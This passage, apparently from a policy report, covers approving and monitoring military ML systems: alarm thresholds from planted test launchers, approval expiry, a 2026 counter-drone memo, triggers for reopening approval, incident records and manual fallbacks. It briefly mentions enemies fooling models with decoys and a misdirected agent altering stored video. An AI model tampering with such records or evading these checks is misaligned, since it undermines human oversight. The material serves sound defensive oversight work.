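The trigger for tightening has to be calculated, or it will go off too often or too late. Suppose the system found 80 per cent of such launchers in trials, and the check raises an alarm when it finds five or fewer of the ten planted each week. If nothing has changed, this will happen in about 3 per cent of weeks, or roughly one false alarm every 30 weeks. If the system's true rate has fallen to 40 per cent, the check has about an 83 per cent chance of raising the alarm in any given week. Testers could reduce both false alarms and missed declines by planting more launchers, but analysts would then spend more time on test pictures.

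This check detects only disguises that the testers know about. Random checks of unmarked footage may reveal others, though slowly. Months without an alarm are therefore a poor reason to widen the system's role, and the red team should test the wider role before anyone approves it.

An expiry date requires the people who want to keep using a system to show that it still deserves approval. Without an expiry date, the system stays in use unless someone objects and explains why a system that seems to work should be stopped. Officials can still renew approval every 90 days without reading the evidence, so each renewal should include at least one new attempt to make the system fail.

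The expiry of an approval can also be dangerous. A ship's gun that shut down automatically when its 90-day approval expired might leave the crew defenceless. The approval for such a system should name an official who can grant a short extension, and its expiry should never trigger an automatic shutdown.

### When delay counts as a risk

On 28 September 2026 Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth signed a memo applying conditional approval to weapons that bring down drones, to speed up their use at US bases and other sites. The Pentagon released it on 2 October. Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits*, reports that approval authorities must treat delay as an operational risk. The memo covers counter-drone equipment in general, not ML specifically.

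Under the department's announcement, which appears in The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*, officials should use interim, conditional or time-bound approvals when tests indicate that the risk is low or manageable. They should reuse earlier approvals and test data for comparable decisions. If officials do not act within 30 days, the applicant notifies the defence secretary's office. Lawyers should generally finish their reviews within 10 days of receiving the information they need. A new department-wide process should cut cybersecurity approvals for tested systems from months to days or weeks.

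Hegseth issued a corrected version of the counter-drone guidance dated 5 November. Under it, officials must record any delay or denial as a "risk of inaction" and report it to Joint Interagency Task Force 401, which coordinates the Pentagon's counter-drone work. Vincent (2026) reports in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* that the correction removed references to a deputy general counsel who was to help with the reviews. Completed legal reviews now go to the department's lawyers through the task force's legal adviser.

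Recording the harm caused by delay is sensible, because people go unprotected while they wait for approval. But officials have an incentive to approve if they must explain a refusal to a task force that wants the equipment and don't have to give a similar explanation for an approval. The announcement mentions no equivalent record for approvals. It would be better if every official recorded both the harm that waiting could cause and the harm that the known weaknesses could cause, and if both entries were kept for comparison with what happened.

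The memo also tells the services not to repeat a weapons safety review for the same system, configuration and use unless a material change creates a new risk. The rule saves effort on hardware, which an enemy usually can't make less safe from a distance. But an unchanged ML system can become riskier when an enemy finds a new way to attack it. If the services apply the rule to ML systems, they should count a new method of attack as a material change.

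### What should reopen the decision

Directive 3000.09 already requires new senior reviews of an approved autonomous weapon if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures become substantially different, so that the weapon falls outside the original approval. The directive does not define "substantially". The project team has a reason to call every change small, so someone outside the team should decide whether a change is substantial.

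| Event | What is now in doubt | Sensible first response |
|---|---|---|
| Model update | Whether old test results describe the new model | Keep the old version in use until testers have rerun the most successful attacks |
| New attack, used or published | Whether the red team tried anything like it | Try it on the system within days, and add checks until the results arrive |
| Changed mission | Whether the evidence supports the new use | Return to the approved use until someone approves the new one |
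| Captured equipment | Whether the enemy still lacks the model | Assume that he has a copy, and use the test results for an attacker with full knowledge |
| Incident | Whether the cause was bad luck, an ordinary fault or an attack | Preserve the evidence, warn other units with the same version, and restrict use |

A changed mission is probably the easiest of these to miss, because it can happen without any change to the software. A busy headquarters might start copying the system's marks into its target list and, within a month, do so routinely. Under the directive, combatant commanders need specific approval to use or modify an exempt autonomous weapon in ways that fall outside its exemption, but the directive does not cover advisory software. For advisory software, the planner needs someone to ask each recipient, perhaps once a month, how they use its output.

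The capture of equipment does not always justify suspending a system's approval. The approval may stand unchanged after the loss of a drone if the system did well in tests against attackers who had a full copy of it. But if the case for approval depended on keeping the model secret, the approval should lapse until developers have replaced the model. Even the replacement may share weaknesses with the model the enemy now holds.

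Not every event should restart the whole approval process, or developers might stop repairing a model to avoid the paperwork. The official can agree in advance that minor updates need only a short set of tests, as long as an independent reviewer can demand more.

Suspending a system should be easier than restarting it. The commander on the spot should be able to stop using it immediately, without asking the official who approved it, because a trick that fools the system once may work again within the hour. A commander who needs permission to stop may also carry on rather than ask. Restarting should require that official's agreement and an explanation of what went wrong. Otherwise, the commander may restart the system because the unit is short of people.

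### The incident record and the fallback

After a suspected attack, investigators need the original video or document as well as the system's answer. Otherwise they may never learn whether an enemy deceived the model or the model made a mistake. The record should also identify the versions of the model and software, the sensors in use, and any standing instructions to a language model. It should show what the operator saw and did, how much time the operator had, and what happened afterwards.

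A useful record includes attacks that failed. If an analyst spots a decoy that fooled the model, no one gets hurt and the unit may not think the event worth reporting. But developers can learn from the decoy what the enemy is trying, and another unit's analyst may not spot the next one. Units will stop sending such reports if commanders treat each one as an embarrassment.

Missed targets are harder to record because the system flags nothing when it overlooks one. The unit could keep all its video for 30 days, so that investigators who later learn where a launcher stood can review it to see why the system missed the launcher. The unit should store the video where neither the model nor a misdirected agent can alter it, and be able to destroy it quickly if the enemy is about to capture the site.

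The unit also needs a way to work without the system, and named people who know how to do so. In the image-ranking example, analysts who lost the ranking and chose images at random would see three of the day's 60 launchers instead of 45. They might see more by choosing images of roads and clearings where launchers have parked before, but only if someone has kept a current record of those places. The fallback must not use the same model, even under another name.

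The unit would miss many launchers if it practised the fallback on live missions. Analysts can practise on last week's stored video instead and compare their results with what the system found. This keeps their skills up, and they may occasionally find a launcher that the system missed. The exercise should also time the switch to the fallback, which is no help if it starts after the commander has to act.
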